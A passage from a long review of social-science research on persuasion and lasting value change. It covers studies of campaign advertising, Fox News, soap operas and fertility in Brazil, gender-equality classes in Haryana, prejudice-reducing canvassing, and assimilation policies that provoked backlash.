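|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
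| Television advertising, governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, special state election | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The effect of the television advertising disappeared within a week.

A few campaigns did persuade voters close to an election, after unusual efforts to find the right audience. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to identify those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The letters corrected a mistaken belief and changed some votes. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets attacking the Republican governor. Support for his opponent seemed to rise among Black voters but fall among white voters. The canvassers' organisation had not predicted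 this backlash and discovered it only by running an experiment, after which it removed many white voters from its list.

Advertisements have similarly small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some participants one or two current campaign advertisements and others an advertisement for car insurance, then surveyed them immediately. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that could be due to chance.

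The researchers found little sign that the small averages concealed large effects on particular people. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The largest positive effect in any week was 0.43 points, according to the study's *Errata*, but chance alone would produce about this much variation between weekly samples. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found that online advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on actual votes.

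### The arrival of Fox News

The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available on cable in about a fifth of American towns. Neighbouring towns often received it in different years because their cable companies had signed different agreements. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to compare changes in the vote across 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel arrived.

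The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. It is 3 to 8 percent if the audience includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11 to 28 percent if it includes only people whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing. Some of the effect came from people who would not otherwise have voted. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition weakens persuasion.

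Republicans gained about 0.7 points in Senate races too, even though Fox News did not cover most of those candidates. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that the channel shifted viewers' general political outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate. This is closer to a change in values than anything the campaign experiments found, but votes alone are not enough to confirm that values changed. The effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, while the channel remained on the air.

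Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 percent of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had classed as lacking Fox News on cable did have it. With better data, DellaVigna and Kaplan's method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Their own method relied on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies mostly assigned numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics. A better position led people to watch Fox News for about 2.5 more minutes a week, and this raised the Republican vote among them by 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened if Fox News had not been on cable:

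| Election | Republican vote added by Fox News | Share of its Democratic viewers who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points | 58% |
| 2004 | 3.59 points | 27% |
| 2008 | 6.34 points | 28% |

Their estimate for 2000 is therefore close to the earlier one, and their much larger estimates are for later elections. They say the effect grew because the channel's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008 and its coverage became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than the researchers had expected.

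The later figures also depend on how the model treats time. It places each viewer and each channel on a scale from left to right, and every year it moves viewers towards the channels they watch:

new position = (old position + 0.052 × weekly hours × channel's position) ÷ (1 + 0.052 × weekly hours) + random change

In the model, someone who watches one channel for an hour a week moves about 5 percent of the way towards its position in a year, and about 40 percent in ten years. Nobody reacts against a channel by moving in the opposite direction, and people who stop watching do not drift back towards their old views. The model therefore assumes lasting change instead of testing for it. If the influence of each year's viewing fades, the 2008 figure is probably too high.

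In the model, viewers' freedom to stop watching also limits a channel's influence. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have attracted more viewers with more centrist coverage. By 2008 it was slightly further to the right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes, because more extreme coverage drives away the liberal viewers whom the channel could influence most. A single owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC would have had far more power. The Republican vote in 2008 would have been 29 points higher if that owner had done all it could to help the Republicans than if it had done the same for the Democrats, though this figure rests on the same assumptions.

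### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla ran a field experiment to test what happens when loyal viewers switch channels. In September 2020 they recruited 763 people who, according to Fortune (2022), typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 92 percent were Republicans. The researchers randomly chose more than 300 of them, paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen.

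Yale Alumni Magazine reports that after a month, these viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They were also 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They thought less of Donald Trump and became more aware of bias on Fox News, but they did not change party.

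Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering. In Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview about the study, they say that channels select information that helps their side. CNN, for example, gave much more time to the severity of the pandemic, while Fox News played it down. Viewers who switched channels therefore learned things they had not heard, and much of the change was in factual beliefs.

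Most of the paid viewers went back to Fox News when the payments stopped. Kalla told the magazine that the later data are inconclusive but that many of the effects appear to have faded. By contrast, the students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study kept reading foreign news after their paid quizzes ended. They had no comparable domestic source, while the American viewers already had a channel they preferred. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences do not want to watch anything else.

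### Russian television in Ukraine

American studies mostly report average effects, which can hide people shifting in opposite directions. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, looked for such shifts in north-eastern Ukraine, where some homes near the border could receive Russian television through an ordinary aerial. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and while fighting continued in the east. Russian channels were openly hostile to the new Ukrainian government. The researchers compared election results in places with stronger and weaker reception, and surveyed residents.

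On average, Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties. The effect was strongest among people who already leaned towards Russia and much weaker among those with firmly pro-Western views, some of whom seem to have moved further away from Russia. Nazi radio had a similar effect, increasing hostility to Jews where anti-Semitism had a long history and possibly reducing it elsewhere. A broadcaster can therefore win votes overall while making a country more divided. But these votes were cast during a crisis, while the broadcasts were still on the air, so they do not show how long either reaction lasted.

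### Entertainment television in Italy

The longest-lasting effect of television on voting came from programmes with almost no political content. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, later called Mediaset, spread across Italy with films, soap operas, quiz shows and cartoons. Some towns received it several years before others, depending on the terrain and where the transmitters were. Berlusconi did not enter politics until 1994, and his party did not exist when the network first spread, so he could not have chosen the first towns to help it.

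Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) compared these towns in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*. In the 1994 election, Berlusconi's party won about one percentage point more of the vote in those that had received the network early. The advantage lasted through five elections, until 2008, although by then people everywhere had been able to watch the same channels for many years.

The effect came mainly from people who had been children when the network arrived and from older people, two groups that watched a lot of television. Durante and colleagues think it worked differently in each group. Older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. People who had watched as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. The researchers argue that this made them more receptive to simple populist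 language, whoever used it. In 2013, when the populist Five Star Movement first ran for parliament, it also did better among people who had grown up with early access.

This is good evidence that television can affect voting decades later, but weaker evidence of lasting persuasion. Nobody designed the programmes to produce these voters, and the effect on the young may have come from losing activities that television replaced, such as reading. Lower civic involvement could reflect a change in values, but election results can't show this.

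### Social media feeds

Algorithms select much of what people see on social media. Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. For three months, users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were or how they felt about the other party.

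These studies were large enough to rule out all but small effects. But they changed the feeds of people who had used the platforms for years, at the height of a campaign that was also reaching them through other media. An algorithm could already have influenced them in ways that three months without it would not undo.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that this happens. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they continued to see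 those activists' posts after the algorithm was turned off. Neither switch affected which party people identified with.

Feeds can also change how people feel about their opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days warmed feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. The researchers compare this effect with roughly three years of change in the American public, but the experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasted.

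Longer exposure to creators whom people choose to follow may have broader effects. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December 2024, and paid some of them for correct answers to quizzes about the videos. The paid participants adopted more liberal policy positions. Creators who mostly discussed nonpolitical subjects had a larger effect per political video, apparently because viewers trusted them more.

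### Single messages and whole channels

A visit from a canvasser has no detectable effect on the average vote, yet Fox News seems to have shifted elections. Both can be true partly because experiments miss very small effects. If a message moves the vote by 0.1 percentage points, a simple experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Regular viewers of a news channel hear thousands of messages a year. The effects of these messages can't add up in full, or a year of viewing would convert almost everyone, but the total could be noticeable if even a small fraction of each effect accumulated.

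How much persuasion accumulates depends on how quickly each effect fades. *Dynamic Persuasion*, which reports three experiments with partisan media, found that the effect of a short article or video can last up to a week, and concludes that accumulation from repeated exposure is very hard to detect experimentally. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each week of viewing adds 0.1 points to a party's support and that a tenth of the accumulated effect fades every week. The total levels off at 1 point, when each week's gain equals its loss. If people then stop watching, about a third of the effect remains after ten weeks and less than 1 percent after a year.

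A channel can therefore keep influencing people for as long as it is on the air, without changing any of them permanently. This would explain why the Fox News effect did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, and why many effects of watching CNN seem to have faded once people went back to Fox News.

The two kinds of study also make different comparisons. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement on people already living through a presidential campaign, and they point out that this is not the effect of the campaign as a whole. A new channel changes the news people receive every day, including which subjects they hear about. Comparisons between towns also capture what viewers pass on to their neighbours, which experiments comparing individuals usually miss.

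Of these television studies, only the Italian one found an effect long after the difference in access had ended, and the programmes that caused it were not made to persuade anyone.

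## Soap operas, school lessons and doorstep conversations about social values

Brazilian women had fewer children once they could watch soap operas, although nobody designed the programs for that purpose. Family size, the standing of women, religion and prejudice are closer to values than the votes and candidate ratings in most American studies, because they concern how people think they and others ought to live. Researchers have measured the effects of entertainment, school lessons and conversation on all four.

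### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraception was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. People of all classes watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, of a single network, Rede Globo.

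In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea coded the main characters of 115 Globo novelas. Of the leading women aged 50 or younger, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Families were small partly because a story usually followed four or five of them, and larger ones would have given the writers too many characters to handle. Some writers were also in trouble with the military government and used their scripts to promote new ideas, such as women's emancipation. But the novelas did not deal explicitly with family planning.

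Globo's signal reached four of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970 and 3,147 of them in 1991. The researchers compared changes in births in areas gaining the signal with changes in areas still without it, adjusting for wealth, education, marriage and the number of doctors and nurses. A woman in an area with the signal was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of 6 percent and about the same difference as two more years of schooling made. Birth rates did not change among women under 25 but fell by 11 percent among those aged 35 to 44, so the novelas seem to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than start later. The effect was strongest in poor and less educated households. La Ferrara and colleagues' 2012 published version reaches the same main conclusions.

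Television explains only a small part of Brazil's falling birth rate. Between the 1970 and 1991 censuses, the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had borne fell by 0.62, and the researchers attribute a reduction of 0.03 to the television signal in areas that received it. That is about a twentieth of the fall, but the count includes children born before the signal arrived, so it understates television's effect on later decisions about having children.

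Globo reached the most developed areas first, where families were already smaller, but births in an area did not begin to fall until the signal arrived. Which companies got broadcasting licences also depended more on political favours than on anything connected with family size. These facts make it unlikely that Globo simply followed a decline already under way.

It is harder to show that the stories mattered, rather than television in general. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no clear effect on births, although a second channel may change little where people already have one. Globo's effect was larger among women close in age to the leading characters. Parents also copied the characters' names. According to Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013), the chance that an area's 20 most popular names for newborns included one from that year's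 novelas was about 33 percent with Globo's signal and 8.5 percent without it.

The census recorded births, not opinions. Women may have come to want smaller families, or they may have wanted them already and learned from television that small families were respectable. Births are also an unusual measure of whether a change in values lasts, because a woman who decides at 40 not to have another child can rarely reverse that decision later, even if her preference changes.

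### Cable television in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) used a survey that followed the same people in 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that time. Women in those villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions and more freedom to go out.

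Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data. They could reproduce most of the results, but the effect on attitudes to violence depended heavily on how they measured it. Survey respondents had said whether a beating would be acceptable in each of six situations, such as a wife cooking badly or neglecting the children.

| Measure of attitudes to wife-beating | Change when cable arrived |
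|---|---|
| Number of situations in which a woman accepts it, out of six | −0.16 |
| The same, without one misdescribed question | −0.11 (borderline) |
| The same six, women with some education | −0.32 |
| The same six, women with no education | −0.06 |
| Chance that a woman rejects it in every situation | None detectable |

Jensen and Oster described one question as about a wife whose parents fail to provide expected money or jewellery. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misuses household money, because a suspected dowry murder was in the news. That question accounted for a third of the effect.

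Cable hardly changed the answers of Indian women with no education, who made up 54 percent of the sample, whereas in Brazil the least educated households changed most. Uneducated Indian women watched less television, but in villages with cable, 83 percent of those with a set at home watched at least once a week, so lack of exposure is probably only part of the explanation.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubt that 21 villages were enough to detect effects of this size reliably, which raises the risk that some of the positive findings arose by chance. Women's answers shifted suspiciously fast, within a year of cable arriving, and on some questions they shifted even among women with no television at home. These women could have watched at a neighbour's house, but something else may have changed in those villages at the same time. The data do not show which programmes anyone watched.

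The finding on women's independence is more robust and held under most of the alternative measures. It is based on questions such as who decides on major purchases and whether a woman needs permission to go to the market. Her husband and his family have a large say in both, so her answers may reflect the household more than her own values.

### Lessons on gender equality in Haryana

A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Haryana provides much firmer evidence, and it tested lessons that were meant to change pupils' views. Haryana has 1.20 boys for every girl among children up to age six, the most skewed ratio of any Indian state. The state government allowed Breakthrough, a human rights organisation, to hold classes on gender equality in 150 government secondary schools, with another 164 schools for comparison.

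The classes began in 2014 with pupils in grades 7 and 8 and ran for two and a half school years. They consisted of 27 sessions of 45 minutes, or about 20 hours. In one session, pupils listed who did each household chore in their families, then compared lists and saw that women and girls did most of the work. Others taught them how to argue their case at home, for example to persuade their parents to let them marry later. The programme appealed to human rights and to practical benefits, such as better outcomes for the children of educated mothers. Thirteen of the 15 facilitators were men, because the job required travel and families in the region restrict women's movements.

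Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, collected data from about 14,000 pupils. Three and a half months after the programme ended, participants were 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of gender equality. The programme had converted 16 percent of the views that had been against equality, a measure similar to a persuasion rate. Two years after the programme ended, the effect was still 0.16 standard deviations, almost 90 percent of its earlier size. The attitude measure combined questions on several subjects, including women's jobs and women in politics, so a shift in it is closer to a change in values than a new opinion on one policy would be.

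Some pupils received further teaching during the two years. Dhar and colleagues learned in 2019 that Breakthrough had returned to 59 of the schools in 2017 and 2018 to teach the younger pupils an extra module. This averaged about two more sessions per pupil across all participants. The extra teaching probably can't account for most of the persistence, but it makes the retained share slightly less impressive.

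Parents' attitudes made no detectable difference to the effect of the Haryana classes. In Germany, by contrast, Nazi indoctrination had a larger lasting effect in places where anti-Semitic parties had once been popular. The Haryana classes asked pupils to discuss and question what they heard at home. This may have helped, but it wasn't tested, because no comparison group received the same content as a lecture.

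Pupils also reported changes in their behaviour, of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations in both surveys. Boys reported doing more chores and giving their older sisters more encouragement to go to college. Girls did not report doing fewer chores, and they could hardly have done fewer unless someone else in the family did more. By the second survey, the effect on attitudes was also clearly larger among boys than among girls.

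The researchers also directly observed whether girls applied for a college scholarship and whether pupils signed a public petition against dowry. Both measures moved in the expected direction, but the evidence for either change is weak. Girls' stated ambitions for education and work did not rise, perhaps because they were already high.

Pupils might have been repeating what the course had taught them to say. To test for this, the researchers had asked them beforehand whether they had implausible virtues, such as never being jealous of anyone's good fortune. Pupils who claimed many of these virtues expressed more support for equality in every school, but the programme's effect was no larger among them. This suggests that a wish to please did not produce the effect, but pupils without that wish could still have learned which answers sounded right, so the weak results on observed actions leave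 some doubt. The second survey, when pupils were 17 on average, was also too early to show whether the classes would affect whom they married, whether they worked or how they treated their own daughters.

### Religious lessons and adult faith in Germany

German school reforms provide evidence on adults. West Germany's constitution made religious education a regular school subject, and pupils took Catholic or Protestant classes from church-approved teachers. High-school graduates had received about 1,000 hours of religious education, compared with 240 hours of physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began letting families choose a non-religious ethics class instead.

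Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, combined three surveys of up to 58,000 adults who started school between 1950 and 2004. They compared people who went to school before and after the reform in one state with people of the same ages in states where nothing changed at that time. Adults whose schooling came after the reform rated themselves 0.07 standard deviations less religious and were less likely to pray or to attend or belong to a church. The effects were mostly limited to predominantly Catholic counties.

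The effect of 0.07 is much smaller than the result from 20 hours of classes in Haryana, but it is an average that includes pupils who kept taking religious education. The researchers could not tell which pupils had switched to ethics. If, hypothetically, a quarter had switched and only they had changed, the average effect on them would be four times as large. The survey also reached many people decades after they left school. But churches modernised their own lessons once they had a competitor, so some of the effect may not have come from the switch to ethics.

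Religiosity was not already following a different trend in states that had yet to change their rules. The result also held in comparisons of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. But the comparison included only eleven states, so some of the more detailed estimates are imprecise.

The reform had no detectable effect on trust, volunteering, interest in politics or satisfaction with democracy. The alternative to religion was an ethics class, not a free period, so this result does not mean that moral teaching is useless. Besides faith, the reform changed work and family life. People who had grown up under the new rules worked and earned more and had fewer children. A change in religious values could well influence such decisions, and Arold and colleagues suggest that people may have become more materialistic, or just spent less time in church.

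### An evangelical course in the Philippines

Churches also teach adults. International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity, offers very poor Filipino families a course in Christian theology and values. The course consisted of 15 weekly half-hour sessions, and the charity let researchers decide at random whom to invite. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2018) reports what happened to the families afterwards, using data on 6,276 households.

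Six months after the course, invited households were more religious than the others and had higher incomes. They were no more satisfied with life, and they ranked themselves lower economically relative to other people. After 30 months, they were no longer more intensely religious than the others, but their members were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

The course therefore changed which church people belonged to for longer than it changed the strength of their faith, possibly because people who join a congregation gain friends and habits that last after the enthusiasm fades. A survey at six months would have shown a rise in religiosity with no sign that it was temporary.

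### Conversations on the doorstep

The Haryana and Philippine programmes both took many hours, but researchers in the United States have tested whether a single conversation can reduce prejudice for months. In May 2015 the journal *Science* retracted an early canvassing study of this idea by Michael LaCour and Donald Green. PBS reports that LaCour denied the accusations against him but said he could not prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

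The following month, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran their own experiment in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. Two gay and transgender rights groups feared a backlash and were sending canvassers to talk with voters. In Broockman and Kalla (2016), *Durably reducing transphobia*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, whom the researchers had randomly divided into groups. In the conversation about transgender people, which lasted around ten minutes, canvassers encouraged voters to take another person's point of view.

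A brief doorstep conversation with a canvasser reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business it also increased support for laws against discrimination. Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* reports that the drop in prejudice was larger than the shift in American attitudes to gay people between 1998 and 2012. Canvassers who were not transgender were as effective as those who were.

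Kalla and Broockman, who had found that canvassing has on average no effect on votes in general elections, tested the method more widely in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In three experiments in seven parts of the country, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. The conversations produced a lasting reduction in hostility, which the researchers attribute to canvassers exchanging personal stories with voters without judging what they said.

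*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, by Kalla and Broockman (2023), separates the parts of a story exchange. A voter may recall an experience of their own that resembles the other group's, tell the story of someone they know from that group, or hear about a group member's experiences. The experiments support the last, which Kalla and Broockman call perspective-getting. The voter's own storytelling may therefore matter less than early accounts of the method suggested.

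Few other studies have shown that such a short conversation can have any effect three months later. But three months is much shorter than the follow-ups in India and the Philippines, and the method requires a lot of labour. In the 2020 experiments, each canvasser talked with an average of 30 voters.

### Prejudice experiments taken together

Successful experiments are more likely to be published and remembered, so the best-known results may be more favourable than those of the field as a whole. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. The average intervention reduced prejudice by 0.36 standard deviations. This would raise an American's rating of Black people by about 8 points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

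The average depends heavily on the size of the study. The last column below converts each effect to the same 100-point scale.

| People who received the intervention | Number of studies | Effect, in standard deviations | Points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 | 13 |
| 26 to 34 | 74 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 35 to 48 | 75 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 49 to 77 | 70 | 0.34 | 7 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 | 4 |

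An intervention should not work better because fewer people received it, so the most likely explanation for the larger effects in small studies is publication bias. A small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, and small studies with weaker results tend to stay unpublished. When Paluck and colleagues extrapolated the pattern across all the studies to a hypothetical study large enough to have almost no random error, the predicted reduction in prejudice was zero. This extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it suggests that even 0.19 may be too high.

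Lasting effects are rarer still in this research. About 76 percent of the studies tested what Paluck and colleagues call light-touch interventions, which are cheap and take less than ten minutes. Their long-term effects remain unclear. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used college students, and only 7 percent of the outcomes measured were behaviours. Very few studies tested mass media, the method most relevant to changing a whole population.

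The review picks out a few large, careful field experiments, including work that tracked the effects of conversations over time, but these also often found limited effects. Several field experiments, like Paluck's earlier one with a Rwandan radio drama, changed how people acted towards another group without changing their attitudes. Paluck and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would revert to match the old attitudes, but few studies have continued long enough to find out.

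The Haryana programme is not in the review, which leaves out most gender prejudice, but its effect of 0.18 standard deviations is close to the average for the largest studies. Americans' feelings towards gay people warmed by about six times as much between 1984 and 2016, as the average rating of gay people on the 100-point scale rose from 31 to 61.

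## Assimilation policies that strengthened what they opposed

When West German states let pupils take ethics instead of religious education, the pupils grew up slightly less religious on average. But governments that have tried to suppress a group's language or religious dress have sometimes strengthened the group's identity. This backlash is well documented in a few cases. These governments used force as well as words, though, so their failures may be weak evidence about persuasion alone.

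### The ban on German in American schools

In 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the American population, and other Americans generally considered them well integrated. Many of their children nonetheless had lessons in German, at Lutheran and Catholic schools or at bilingual public schools in cities such as Cincinnati and Indianapolis. After the United States went to war with Germany in 1917, the language came under suspicion. Indiana and Ohio banned it from elementary schools, including private ones, in 1919. The Supreme Court overturned such laws for private schools in 1923, but most church schools never went back to teaching in German.

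Fouka's *Backlash* (2020) found that the ban on German in Indiana and Ohio schools made the sons of German immigrants less assimilated as adults. In the 2016 working paper, Fouka tested whether men young enough to have been at school during the ban differed more from older men in those states than in neighboring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no language laws. She traced 14,593 men from the border counties in the 1920 census to the census of 1930 or 1940, which showed what they had named their children and, in 1930, whom they had married.

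She scored first names from 0, for names that nobody of German origin had, to 100, for names that only people of German origin had. Men who had been at school during the ban gave their children names with higher scores, a shift equivalent to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted.

Army records show that they were also less likely to volunteer between 1940 and 1942, when doing so could mean fighting their parents' country. In states with a ban, the volunteering rate was 9.6 percentage points lower among men of German parentage young enough to have been affected, compared with about 2 points lower among older men. Fouka's main estimate of the ban's effect is a 7-point reduction, which is large given that only 13 percent of the younger men volunteered. The ban had no detectable effect on Italian Americans, who had no comparable network of schools to lose.

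The result for marriage is much weaker. In the working paper, the ban made men 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry a woman of German descent, but only after Fouka adjusted for the number of potential German partners. Without this adjustment, the estimate was negative. She also reassigned the ban at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large as the real ones. The results for names and volunteering passed this test, but the marriage result did not. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* describes a version of the study in which the marriage effect was only about 1 percentage point, on a base of 40 percent.

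Only two of the states in this comparison, Indiana and Ohio, banned German by name. Something else that happened there, such as greater hostility towards Germans, could therefore have affected the same age group. Fouka replies that hostility peaked during the war, when the older men were the ones looking for wives, and that campaigners against German were about as active in Michigan as in Ohio.

Other evidence suggests the backlash was not a general reaction to English-only schooling. Warren also summarises a study by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, which covered English-only laws across the country and immigrants of all languages. On average, the laws made very little difference to whether children became fluent in English, how long they stayed in school or whether they later served in the Second World War. Most of the children were learning English quickly anyway.

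### How pressure can strengthen an identity

In Fouka's explanation, some parents want their children to keep the family's culture, and a school that teaches in German helps them. When the state bans teaching in German, committed parents compensate by speaking more German at home or sending their children to a German Sunday school. These efforts alone might only offset the ban. But the children also spend time with others whose parents are doing the same, which makes the shared identity more rewarding, and the combined effect can be greater than the school's was.

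If this is right, the backlash should be strongest in families and communities that cared most about being German. The results for names fit well. Fathers affected by the ban gave their children more German names if both of their own parents were German, but not if their mother came from another background. The effect was also larger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to teaching in German, and in counties with fewer Germans, where parents could not rely on their children's friends to pass on the culture. Volunteering fits less well, because it fell just as much among men with only one German parent. Poorer schooling cannot explain any of these results, since men affected by the ban spent slightly longer in education.

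Fouka's *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (2023) adds figures on Sunday schools and German church services as direct evidence that communities compensated for the ban. Fouka also notes that schools helped to turn the regional peoples of nineteenth-century France into Frenchmen, while attempts to make Prussia's minorities German and to secularise education in Turkey provoked a backlash. She concludes that such policies work better when people can realistically adopt the new identity and benefit from doing so, and when the state enforces the rules strictly. Rohner and Zhuravskaya's *The Economics of Nation-Building* (2024) also finds both successes and failures, so backlash is a risk of forced assimilation but not its usual result.

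### Headscarves in French schools

In 2004 France banned conspicuous religious symbols from state schools, which mainly affected Muslim girls who wore headscarves. In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, Abdelgadir and Fouka (2020) studied the ban's effects on these girls. Economic Research Forum's *France's headscarf ban* (2019) reports that Muslim girls fell further behind other girls in secondary education, and the gap more than doubled. As adults, affected Muslim women were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job and almost three points more likely to be outside the labour force, according to figures The Forward quotes from the study.

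*Stanford scholars report French headscarf ban adversely impacts Muslim girls* explains that Muslim girls felt more discriminated against under the ban, which made it harder for them to finish school. But a girl can leave school because she isn't allowed to wear a headscarf in class and still hold the same values as before. PoliSciData, which summarises the study, reports that religious identification and identification with France both became stronger. The ban therefore seems to have made some Muslim women more attached to their religion without turning them against the country.

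Researchers also disagree about the harm. Economic Policy's *Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools* describes work by Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete Hernandez that links the school ban to an improvement.

### Islamic schools in Indonesia

Indonesia's government tried to compete with religious education by building schools. Between 1973 and 1980 President Suharto, an authoritarian ruler, used oil revenue to build up to 61,000 primary schools. He wanted them to unite the country around its national language and Pancasila, the state's secular ideology, partly at the expense of Islamic subjects. The government built the most schools in places where many children were not enrolled, and these places often had well-established Islamic schools. Some preachers told parents to keep their children away from the new schools, which they called "school in hell".

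Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025), in *Religion, Education, and the State*, found that Muslim communities responded to new state schools by building more Islamic schools. After a state school opened in a village, Islamic primary schools opened there at twice the usual rate for about six years. New Islamic junior secondary schools were most common six to nine years after the state school opened, when its first pupils were ready for them. The response was stronger in places with more religious endowments and better land for rice. The price of rice rose by 280 percent between 1972 and 1973, so many farmers had more to give.

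The newer Islamic schools taught more religion where there were more state schools, rather than becoming more secular to attract pupils. For every additional state school per 1,000 children in a district, Islamic junior secondary schools founded after 1972 devoted 2.4 percentage points more of their class time to religion. The average Islamic day school devotes 26 percent. These figures come from 2018 and 2019 timetables, so they do not show what the schools taught when they opened.

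Bazzi and colleagues measured the effect on pupils by comparing people young enough to attend the new state schools with people slightly too old, both in districts that received many schools and in districts that received few. They also compared election results across districts.

| Outcome | Effect of one more state school per 1,000 children |
|---|---|
| Completing education at an Islamic primary school | 7 percent less likely |
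| Attending an Islamic school at any level | 5 percent more likely |
| Vote for Suharto's party in 1977 | 2.5 percentage points lower |
| Index of prayer, fasting and other religious practice in 2008 | 19 percent higher |
| Support for Pancasila | None detectable |
| Support for Islamic law | None detectable |

The programme therefore drew children away from Islamic primary schools but increased their contact with Islamic education overall. Much of this increase came from a shortage of state secondary schools rather than backlash against the government. Oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, and the state built far fewer secondary schools than it had planned. Islamic schools took many of the pupils who wanted to continue, and nearly 80 percent of students in Islamic secondary schools had come from state primaries.

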